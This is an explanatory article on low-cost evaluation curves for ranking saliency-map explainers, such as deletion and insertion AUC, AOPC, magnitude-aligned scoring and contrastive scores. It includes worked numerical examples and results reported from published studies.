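# Low-cost evaluation curves for ranking saliency and feature-attribution explainers

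## What explainers produce and why they are ranked with curves

An image classifier is a trained model, today usually a neural network, that takes an image's pixels and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, without reasons. An explainer is a procedure that estimates how important each part of an input was to one such prediction. For an image, it produces a saliency map, which has one importance value per pixel or region and is usually displayed as a heat map over the picture. Researchers have proposed dozens of explainers, and two of them applied to the same prediction often mark different parts of the image. Evaluation curves can rank explainers with little labor or computation, because nobody has to judge the maps or train a new model. A program removes, restores or disturbs parts of the image in an order set by the explainer's importance values, records how the model's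 output changes, and summarizes the resulting curve as a number.

### One goldfish, three heat maps

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives a typical example using a goldfish photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a widely used classifier called ResNet50. Three explainers, RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME, produced different heat maps for the class "goldfish". Each map should show what ResNet50 used, which may not be the fish, or may be only part of it. A viewer can therefore easily see which map fits the fish best without knowing which is most accurate. As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a classifier can learn to detect cows by the grass around them. A map that marks the grass would then be correct even though it looks wrong.

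In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which their explainer marked pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The heat map can't show whether the explainer is wrong or the network has learned to associate butterflies with leaves. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty explainer from a faulty model, or either of these from side effects of altering the image.

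The network's weights contain no list of important pixels to check an explainer against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is only one prediction but an unknown importance for every feature. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns, and infinitely many sets of values add up to the same score. Every explainer therefore needs assumptions to arrive at one answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026) list several in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input to compare with. Two explainers with different assumptions can give different maps even when both work as designed.

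### How the main explainers work

Some explainers read gradients from inside the model. Others only run the model on altered copies of the input, so they need no access to its internals.

**Plain gradients.** Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large magnitude means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. For colour images, they kept the largest magnitude across the colour channels.

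**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient can be zero at the input even though the feature mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at x = 2 the plain gradient is 0, so the only input gets no importance. Their remedy is to move in a straight line from a baseline x′, for images usually an all-black one, to the actual input x, and to accumulate the gradients of the model's output F on the way:

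$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, half of the path lies on the slope, so the input receives a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in output. In general, the values add up to F(x) − F(x′).

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer, where the channels still keep a rough layout of the picture. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, sums the channels using these averages as weights, and sets negative results to zero. For the VGG network, this gives a grid of only 14 by 14 values.

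LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, records the model's output each time, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the samples closest to the original image. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation.

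**SHAP.** *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) measures feature importance with Shapley values from cooperative game theory. A feature's importance is the change in the model's expected output when that feature is added to those already present, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. Kernel SHAP estimates these values with a regression like LIME's but with different sample weights, and Deep SHAP approximates them faster by passing contributions backwards through the network.

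**RISE**, introduced by Petsiuk and colleagues, applies thousands of random masks to the image, runs the model on each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the model gave for that copy. A pixel scores high if the probability tends to stay high when that pixel is visible. RISE generates the masks as 7 by 7 grids and smoothly enlarges them to image size, because masking pixels one at a time can make the model's output change erratically.

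| Explainer | Output for an image | Work for one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | One value per pixel | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | One value per pixel | 20 to 300 gradient calls |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse grid, enlarged to a pixel map | One forward and one partial backward pass |
| LIME | One weight per segment | One forward pass per sample; 1,000 samples in the tests by Petsiuk and colleagues |
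| Kernel SHAP | Usually one weight per segment | One forward pass per sampled subset of segments |
| Deep SHAP | One value per pixel | Backward passes, compared with reference inputs |
| RISE | One value per pixel | 4,000 forward passes for VGG16, 8,000 for ResNet50 |

The difference between pixels and segments matters when measuring how much explainers agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared explanations of a smaller network, ResNet-18. LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the segments of an image in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on a scale from −1 to 1. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the image, ranked the pixels in almost unrelated orders (0.001). Part of the gap probably arises because a few segments are easier to rank consistently than tens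 of thousands of pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP also both fit a linear model to masked segments, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Explainers also disagree on tabular data. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, applied four explainers to one prediction of diabetes made from a table of patient data. SHAP scored the patient's body mass index as evidence against the prediction, while Integrated Gradients scored it as evidence in favour. Practitioners meet such conflicts regularly. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had come across them. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite explainer, or did not know how to decide.

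### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to people. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal. For this classifier, a heat map of the snow is faithful even though it looks odd, and a more plausible map of the animal's face would be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues knew this because they had planted the snow cue, but nobody has that knowledge about a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

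Tests that compare heat maps with human annotation measure plausibility. In the pointing game, a common version, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, such a test penalises the explainer for correctly marking the road. Drawing the boxes also takes labour, and many datasets lack them.

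User studies measure what people can do with an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants to choose which of two text classifiers would do better on new data, to name words that a classifier should ignore, and to say whether they trusted the wolf classifier and how they thought it worked. Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether untrained users could identify the stronger of two networks from their heat maps when both networks made the same predictions. Such tests are useful because an explanation that nobody can use has little value. But a participant's success also depends on the person, the task and the display, and people can trust a convincing picture that is not faithful to the model.

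User studies take a lot of labour. For the choice between two classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues used 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for each setting they compared. The wolf study needed participants who understood how a classifier can rely on a misleading cue, so they recruited 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning, and then three independent evaluators to read the students' reasoning. Repeating such a study for a new explainer is harder than rerunning a program. It needs new participants, because anyone who has already noticed the snow can't be tested on it again, and a change in the participants' background or in the instructions can change the result. Perhaps for these reasons, user studies are uncommon. Rawal and colleagues cite a review of about 300 papers that proposed explainers. One in seven of those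 papers included a user study, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

### From a heat map to a number

Curves take people out of the evaluation and put the question to the model instead. If an explainer has found the parts of the image that the model used, then taking those parts away should change the output quickly. The general recipe has five steps:

1. Rank the features of the image, whether pixels or segments, from most to least important according to the explainer.
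2. Alter the features in that order, a fixed share at a time. Removing them from the full image produces a deletion curve, and restoring them to an empty or blurred image produces an insertion curve.
3. Run the unchanged model on each altered image.
4. Plot the model's response, usually the probability of the class it first predicted, against the share of features altered.
5. Summarise the plot as one number, and average that number over many images.

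The curve depends only on the order in which an explainer ranks the features. Two heat maps with the same ranking get the same score, even if one is concentrated in a small spot and the other is spread faintly across the image.

The recipe also defines a feature as important if altering it changes the output. Explainers such as LIME and RISE also alter the image, so the test shares some of their assumptions. Step 2 is also a problem because an image with a third of its pixels blacked out may be unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that the score could drop for that reason alone. A curve therefore measures faithfulness under particular conditions, and it can be wrong.

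The usual summary in step 5 is the area under the curve (AUC). For K equal steps, with h₀ as the response to the starting image and h₁ to h_K as the responses after each step, the area is approximately

$$AUC \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

Because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the AUC is the average height of the curve. Suppose a program removes a quarter of the image at a time. With explainer A, the class probability goes 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0, and the area is about 0.31. With explainer B, it goes 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0, and the area is about 0.54. Lower is better when the program removes the most important features first, so A ranks above B. Higher is better when the program restores the most important features first. The AUC loses information about the curve's shape. For example, a curve through 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0 has the same area as A's, although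 its first drop is much steeper.

Once every explainer has an average AUC, the explainers can be put in order, and a second test, or a second set of images, will give another order. Rank correlation measures how far two such orders agree. It is 1 when they are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. A common version is Spearman's coefficient:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

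Here n is the number of explainers and dᵢ is the difference between explainer i's positions in the two rankings. If two tests rank four explainers identically except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.8. So ρ can seem high even when the tests disagree about which explainer is best. Krishna and colleagues used the same coefficient to compare orders of features within a single image rather than orders of explainers.

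### Counting the work

Low-complexity evaluation scores explainers using only passes through the existing model, without retraining, annotation or human judges. "Complexity" here refers to the amount of computation required. Map complexity is a separate property that describes how scattered a heat map looks.

Evaluating M explainers on N images in K steps takes about N × K × M forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model on one image. For 1,000 images, 20 steps and 8 explainers, that is 160,000 passes, plus one for each unaltered image. With 20 steps, each step removes about 2,500 pixels from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Removing one pixel at a time would take 50,176 passes for each image and explainer instead of 20.

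This count excludes generating the explanations, which can take far more computation than scoring them. With 8,000 masks per map, RISE alone takes 8 million forward passes to explain 1,000 images, fifty times as many as the program uses to score all eight explainers. Plain gradients take 1,000 backward passes for the same images. A test that retrains the network for every explainer and removal level would require 160 complete training runs for 8 explainers and 20 levels.

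## Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion curves go back to pixel-flipping, a test that Bach and colleagues published in 2015 for images with only two pixel values. The test flips each pixel to the opposite value, starting with the one the explainer ranks highest, and records how the classifier's score changes. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to colour photographs, in which a pixel has no opposite value.

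### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by their importance in the heat map. Starting with the most relevant square, they replaced the squares one at a time with random pixel values. They chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant if losing its content in an arbitrary way lowered the score. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

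$$AOPC = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, f is the score of the class the model first predicted, and the angle brackets stand for an average over all images. AOPC is therefore the average drop in the score, and higher is better. Samek and colleagues stopped after L = 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they were not interested in the order of the irrelevant regions.

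They compared three explainers on 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet and two collections of scene photographs, MIT Places and SUN397. The explainers were plain gradients, deconvolution (which traces the output back through the network, discarding negative evidence) and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP (which divides the output score among the pixels layer by layer). They used a random order of squares as the reference. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. All five authors had helped to invent LRP. They argue that the test gives LRP no built-in advantage, because its rules for dividing the score do not consider the effect of removing pixels.

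With the same classifier, plain gradients did worse than a random order on SUN397 but better than random on MIT Places, at least at first. The classifier was trained on MIT Places images, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are unreliable on photographs from other sources. So an explainer's result on one dataset may not hold on another, even with the same model.

Scoring one explainer on 5,040 images takes about 5 million forward passes, with 100 steps per image and 10 repeats to even out the random values. Two configurations took roughly 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

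### Deletion and insertion in the RISE paper

Petsiuk and colleagues continued deletion until none of the image remained and reported the area under the curve instead of the area over it. They also added the insertion curve, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fill values for the two curves. They started insertion from a blurred image because a plain one can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a grey background for a balloon. Blur reduces this problem because the restored patch has no sharp edge. But blur works poorly for deletion, since a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. They therefore set deleted pixels to a constant value, which is zero (black) in their algorithm.

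They computed deletion and insertion scores for two networks on ImageNet's validation images. They used two other datasets, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, only for the pointing game.

| Explainer | Deletion, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
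| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

The sliding-window explainer covers 64 by 64 patches one at a time and records the effect of each. RISE has the best score in every column, but sometimes by a small margin. For deletion on VGG16, it leads LIME by 0.0034, while its own score had a standard deviation of 0.0025 over three runs with different random masks. RISE also had an advantage because it too works by darkening parts of the image.

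### A four-region example

Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and the model scores it 0.90. Explainer 1 ranks the regions A, B, C, D, and Explainer 2 ranks them C, A, B, D. The deletion and insertion curves both use black as the fill value, so deletion ends with the black image that insertion starts from.

| Curve | Start | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
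| Explainer 1, deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Explainer 2, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| Explainer 1, insertion | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Explainer 2, insertion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With the area formula from the previous section, Explainer 1's deletion area is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{0.90+0.50}{2}+\frac{0.50+0.20}{2}+\frac{0.20+0.10}{2}+\frac{0.10+0.10}{2}\right)=\frac{0.70+0.35+0.15+0.10}{4}=0.325$$

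For insertion, the same sum is (0.25 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90)/4 = 0.65. Explainer 1 scores better on both curves. Explainer 2 ranked region C first, although removing C lowers the score by only 0.05 and adding C alone to the black image raises the score only to 0.15. AOPC gives the same ranking: the average drop over the five points is 0.54 for Explainer 1 and 0.42 for Explainer 2.

### Reading a curve

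The start of a deletion curve is usually the most informative part. Explainer 1's curve falls by 0.40 in the first step, so its top-ranked region carried much of the evidence, while Explainer 2's curve falls by 0.05. Late in the curve, most of the image is black, and the model's output may reflect how it handles black images more than how good the explainer is.

Deletion curves with equal areas can suit different purposes. For example, a curve through 0.90, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 and one through 0.90, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 both have an area of 0.35. The first explainer ranked the strongest region first, followed by two regions whose removal made no difference. The second started less well but had found nearly all the evidence by the halfway point. The first suits someone who wants the single most important region, and the second suits someone who wants all the relevant regions.

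Averages can also hide large differences between images. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports mean insertion scores on 100 ImageNet images of 0.50 for RISE and 0.34 for LIME. The standard deviations across images were 0.26 and 0.25, larger than the gap between the means. With 100 images, the standard error of each mean is only about 0.03, so RISE's higher average is probably not due to chance, but LIME may well have produced the better map for any particular image.

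In the same benchmark, RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet but a worse deletion score than LRP (0.044 against 0.014). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) gives one explanation. Deletion starts from the intact image, so an explainer does well if it sharply marks a small decisive area. Insertion starts from an image with almost no information, so a more spread-out map helps by adding secondary evidence. When the paper's own explainer used a finer grid, its deletion score improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but its insertion score worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper recommends deletion because its early steps test the model on images close to the original.

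Redundant evidence can also make the two scores disagree. In a photograph of two goldfish, either fish may be enough for the prediction. A map that ranks all of one fish ahead of the other will then have a good insertion score, because the first fish restores the prediction, but a poor deletion score, because the second fish keeps the probability high until late in the curve. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, suspect this effect in their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Their explainer, LAX, beat Grad-CAM on insertion (0.735 against 0.668) but lost on deletion (0.423 against 0.339).

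An area also has to be compared with a reference. If evidence for the class is spread across the whole image, any removal order will produce a similar curve, so a low deletion area doesn't show that the explainer is good. Samek and colleagues therefore plotted each explainer's AOPC relative to that of a random order. The advantage over random was much larger on ImageNet than on the two scene datasets, which they attribute to clutter in the scenes, where almost every region contains some evidence.

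### Comparing areas from different models

Areas from different models are harder to compare because models differ in calibration, which is how closely their predicted probabilities match how often they are right. Suppose a second, less confident model gives half the probabilities of the model in the four-region example. With Explainer 1's order, its deletion curve runs 0.45, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, and the area is 0.1625. That looks twice as good as 0.325, even though the explainer ranked the regions in the same order and the curve has the same shape.

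Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, met this problem when they compared the heat maps of several different networks. They first average the curves over all images, then rescale the average curve so that its minimum is 0 and its maximum is 1, and only then take the area. This normalised AUC equals

$$nAUC = \frac{AUC - h_{min}}{h_{max} - h_{min}}$$

where h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest points of the average curve. In the example, both models get 0.28. When Jeanneret and colleagues compared several explainers on a single network, they used the ordinary area, since one model has one calibration.

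Raw areas can easily mislead when compared across networks. Petsiuk and colleagues write that scores are better for ResNet50, as one would expect from the more accurate network, but their table supports this only for insertion. All four explainers have lower, and so better, deletion scores on VGG16. The raw scores don't show whether VGG16's maps are better or its probabilities just fall faster. Normalising removes differences in the scale of the probabilities, but it can't correct for one network being more sensitive to black patches than another.

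### Only the order counts

Deletion and insertion curves use a heat map only to rank pixels, so they ignore how much the pixels' values differ. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, using a heat map of a bird photograph from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients. They multiplied all the map's values by a constant and applied a softmax, which exaggerates the differences between large and small values but keeps their order. Larger constants gave more concentrated maps. The four maps they display range from a broad glow to a small spot but have identical deletion and insertion scores.

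The same thing happens in the four-region example. Explainer 1 could give the regions the values 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, which are the drops in the score as each region disappears. It could also give them 1.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. From these values, a viewer would wrongly conclude that only region A matters, even though removing B lowers the score by another 0.30. Both maps have a deletion area of 0.325.

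Gomez and colleagues propose three more metrics to fill the gap. Sparsity is the map's maximum divided by its mean, after rescaling the map to between 0 and 1. It is 2 for the map that matches the drops and about 3.9 for the concentrated one. Deletion Correlation is the linear correlation between a region's value in the map and the drop in the model's score when that region is removed. It is 1 for the matching map and about 0.74 for the concentrated one. Insertion Correlation is the same measure for the gains in score when regions are inserted.

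On a ResNet50 that classifies bird species, Deletion Correlation was 0.57 for RISE and between 0.31 and 0.36 for the other explainers. Insertion Correlation was slightly negative for all of them. Their scores are therefore poor estimates of how much each region adds during insertion, even when they rank the regions well. Gomez and colleagues don't treat this as a failure, because nobody had designed the explainers to estimate this, and they leave open whether people benefit from sparse or well-calibrated maps.

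Their description of sparsity as a new subject is not quite right, because Samek and colleagues had already measured the complexity of heat maps, separately from AOPC, by saving them as compressed image files. On ImageNet, the average PNG file was 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for plain gradients.

The objection matters more for some uses than for others. A program that keeps the top tenth of the pixels for closer analysis needs only the order. A person looking at a heat map mostly sees the differences in colour, which the curves do not measure. The order can also be partly arbitrary, because when many pixels have the same value, a sorting routine may take those in the top left corner first. Jeanneret and colleagues added a little random noise to one network's maps to prevent this.

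### Scores that use the size of the values

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, build the values into the curve itself. Their Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) compares two quantities at each step k. The model response MR is the class probability, rescaled to run between 0 and 1. The density response DR is the share of the map's total importance that the program has used so far:

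$$DR_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|A_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|A_i|}$$

where A_i is the importance of the i-th feature in the ranking. For deletion, DR is 1 minus this share. The gap |MR − DR| is a penalty. MAS subtracts it from the insertion curve and adds it to the deletion curve, so it makes either score worse.

In the four-region example, the rescaled deletion curve of Explainer 1 runs 1, 0.5, 0.125, 0, 0 and has an area of 0.28. For the map with values 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, the share of importance remaining after each deletion matches the curve exactly, so there is no penalty. For the map with values 1.00, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the first region holds 94% of the importance, but deleting it lowers the model's response only halfway. This map has a penalty of 0.14 and a final score of 0.42.

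Walker and colleagues show the effect on a photograph of a warplane. Left Integrated Gradients gave a noisy map with an insertion area of 0.992. Guided backpropagation, which suppresses negative gradients, gave a much cleaner map with an area of 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 lowered the scores to 0.809 and 0.908, which put guided backpropagation ahead.

They also tested whether a score ranks explainers the same way on every image. They used three explainers per network and 5,000 images from ImageNet and RESISC45, a dataset of aerial scenes. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for chance.

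| Score | ImageNet, ResNet101 | ImageNet, ViT | RESISC45, ResNet101 | RESISC45, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.479 | 0.128 | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| MAS insertion | 0.634 | 0.491 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Deletion | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.181 | 0.117 |
| MAS deletion | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.497 | 0.500 |

ViT is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ordinary scores do badly on the aerial scenes, where their rankings of the three explainers agree from one image to the next at close to chance level. MAS is more consistent in every column. But Walker and colleagues chose explainers whose maps look very different, and for ViT one of the three was a random mask. Consistency also doesn't show that a ranking is accurate, because a score that always put the cleanest map first would be perfectly consistent regardless of which parts of the image the model had used.

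Another difficulty with requiring the values to match the drops is that the drops depend on the removal order. In the four-region example, removing B causes a drop of 0.30 in Explainer 1's order and 0.35 in Explainer 2's, because the regions already removed differ. B therefore has no single correct value for a map to match. MAS and Deletion Correlation both compare a map's values with the drops along its own order, so two maps can each be perfectly aligned and still assign B different values.

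### Steps by value instead of percentage

The curve can also take the attribution values into account by using them to set the steps. A program can remove every pixel with a value above 0.9, then every pixel above 0.8, and so on, instead of removing the top 10% of pixels and then the next 10%. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019), an early example, divides the heat-map values into tenths and computes AOPC from the resulting curve. Its own method scored 0.907 and the others scored below 0.6, a gap the paper attributes to the concentration of the important pixels.

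Defining steps by value creates a new problem, because the number of pixels in a step then depends on the map. Suppose two maps rank regions A to D in the same order, but one gives them the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, deletion removes A, B and C under the first map, and the score drops to 0.10. Under the second map it removes only A, and the score drops to 0.50. The map with the larger bright area looks better only because more of the image is removed.

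Singh and colleagues compared steps by percentage with steps by value. On one image of a handwritten digit, they scored a tight mask and a mask that covered much more than the digit. With either kind of step, the two masks had nearly identical insertion scores and nearly identical deletion scores. They therefore propose Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), which subtracts the size of the mask (the share of pixels above a threshold) from a base score. The base score is high if the model predicts correctly from the pixels above the threshold and fails without them. Their averages for digits placed at random on noisy backgrounds show how much the choice matters. The first five explainers are Grad-CAM and variants of it.

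| Explainer | Insertion by percentage | Insertion by value | Mask size | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.418 | 0.091 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.804 | 0.712 | 0.371 | 0.085 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.805 | 0.716 | 0.378 | 0.084 |
| KPCA-CAM | 0.825 | 0.612 | 0.187 | 0.128 |
| Finer-CAM | 0.742 | 0.616 | 0.318 | −0.027 |
| LAX | 0.906 | 0.917 | 0.205 | 0.582 |

Among the five Grad-CAM methods, KPCA-CAM ranks best when steps are taken by percentage, worst when they are taken by value, and best on MSI. Its masks are the smallest, so a high threshold reveals little of the image and the insertion curve rises late. Taking steps by value therefore penalises the compact maps that MAS and MSI are meant to reward. MSI also has a weakness, because Singh and colleagues searched for the threshold that gives the highest MSI for each model and dataset. LAX's large lead is weak evidence for either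 LAX or MSI, because Singh and colleagues trained LAX on an approximation of the score.

### Reversing the order

All the curves so far delete or insert the most relevant features first, an order often called MoRF. Deletion can also start with the least relevant features (LeRF). A good explainer's curve should then stay high through much of the deletion, so a larger area is better. MoRF deletion tests whether the top-ranked features are necessary for the model's prediction, while LeRF deletion tests whether they are sufficient without the rest.

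LeRF deletion gives exactly the insertion curve in reverse when both use the same fill value. Removing Explainer 1's regions in the order D, C, B, A gives scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.10, and the area is again 0.65. The two curves differ in the RISE setup, where insertion starts from a blurred image and deletion ends with a black one.

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use the reversed order as a reference. Their starting point is that the same score can be excellent for one image and ordinary for another, depending on what other rankings would achieve. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a random ranking, but a single random ranking may happen to be good or bad. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) subtracts the score of the map's own reversal instead:

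$$QGE(e) = q(e) - q(e^{inv})$$

Here q is any quality score where higher is better, e is the map, and e^inv contains the same values in reverse order of rank. For example, the map [0.1, −0.1, 9.0, 4.0] becomes [4.0, 9.0, −0.1, 0.1]. A QGE near zero means the ranking is about as good as an average one, and a negative QGE means it is worse.

In their main tests, Eiras-Franco and colleagues used a form of pixel-flipping that keeps the top-ranked features and sets the rest to zero, which amounts to an insertion curve. Inserting features in reverse order gives the deletion curve read backwards, so QGE here equals the insertion area minus the deletion area, with the same fill value for both. Explainer 1 gets 0.65 − 0.325 = 0.325 and Explainer 2 gets 0.50 − 0.475 = 0.025, so Explainer 2's ranking is barely better than its reversal. Walker and colleagues also recommend subtracting deletion from insertion,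 but with different fill values. On ImageNet, the ordinary difference ranked explainers more consistently than either score alone, with an α of 0.657 for ResNet101 and 0.448 for ViT.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues first tested QGE on two tabular datasets small enough to score every possible ranking of the variables. Avila has 10 variables and therefore 3,628,800 rankings, and Glass has 9 variables and 362,880 rankings. For five inputs from each dataset, they measured how well QGE preserved the order given by the original score, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. QGE kept 85% of pairs in order on Avila, for a τ of 0.70, and τ was 0.74 on Glass. Subtracting the average score of random rankings took more than six random rankings to do as well, while QGE needs only one extra evaluation.

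For larger datasets, they sampled 10,000 random rankings for each of 25 inputs and compared QGE with subtracting one random ranking. QGE raised τ by 0.214 on handwritten digits and by 0.054 on CIFAR. On ImageNet, it raised τ by 0.108 to 0.150, depending on the network, for blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.016 to 0.040 for single pixels.

In these experiments, a high τ shows only that QGE agrees with the original score, not that either is faithful to the model. The random comparison is also weaker than it needs to be, because sharing one random reference among all of an image's explainers would subtract the same number from each score and leave their order unchanged. QGE is most useful for deciding whether a map is good for its particular image, and it requires computing one more curve.

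### Curves for contrastive questions

An ordinary deletion curve tracks the probability of one class, but people often want to know why the model chose one class over another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) define curves for such questions. They black out the top 10% of pixels as ranked by a saliency map, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, and track the probabilities of several classes at each step.

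Their Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) compares the predicted class A with a similar class B, the runner-up from the same group:

$$CCS = AUC_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

Here x_α is the image after removing the fraction α of pixels that rank highest in a map of the evidence for B over A. Suppose a model gives a car photograph a probability of 0.60 for "sports car" (A) and 0.30 for "convertible" (B). If the map correctly marks the evidence for "convertible", blacking out those pixels might change the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.10, increasing the gap from 0.30 to 0.55. Higher values indicate a better map.

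Two related scores use groups from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, with sports cars, cabs and limousines under "car". Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) is for questions such as "why a sports car and not another car?" It averages the fall in the predicted class and the mean rise in the other members of its group. The Contrastive Group Score (CGS) does the same for two whole groups, such as cars and trucks.

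CCS is flawed because it uses the gap between the two classes' probabilities rather than the change in that gap. If the model starts at 0.95 for "sports car" and 0.02 for "convertible", a map that marks only empty sky leaves the gap at about 0.93 for many steps and scores well. CGC and CGS avoid this by subtracting the probabilities for the unaltered image, so the same map would score near zero.

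Elisha and colleagues tested the scores on three datasets and four networks, using contrastive versions of the explainers where needed. The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, multiplied by 100, were as follows.

| Explainer | CCS (higher is better) | CGC (higher is better) | Ordinary deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated Integrated Attributions | 25.07 | 5.38 | 11.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.64 | 4.52 | 14.73 |
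| Score-CAM | 22.10 | 4.40 | 14.59 |
| SHAP | 15.91 | 3.32 | 20.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.48 | 2.68 | 18.45 |

The rankings by CCS and by ordinary deletion differ only in two swaps of adjacent explainers, with a rank correlation of 0.8. The contrastive curves measure something different about the model, but in this test they hardly changed which explainers ranked highest. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, extends Integrated Gradients to several layers of the network and came first on all three scores.

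## Filling removed pixels and retraining the model

In a deletion curve, a falling score is supposed to mean that the removed pixels held evidence the model used. But the score may also fall because the black patches left behind resemble an object, add edges, or make the image off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. A classifier learns from intact photographs, and its training doesn't determine how it should respond to one full of black patches. The curve alone can't show which cause lowered the score.

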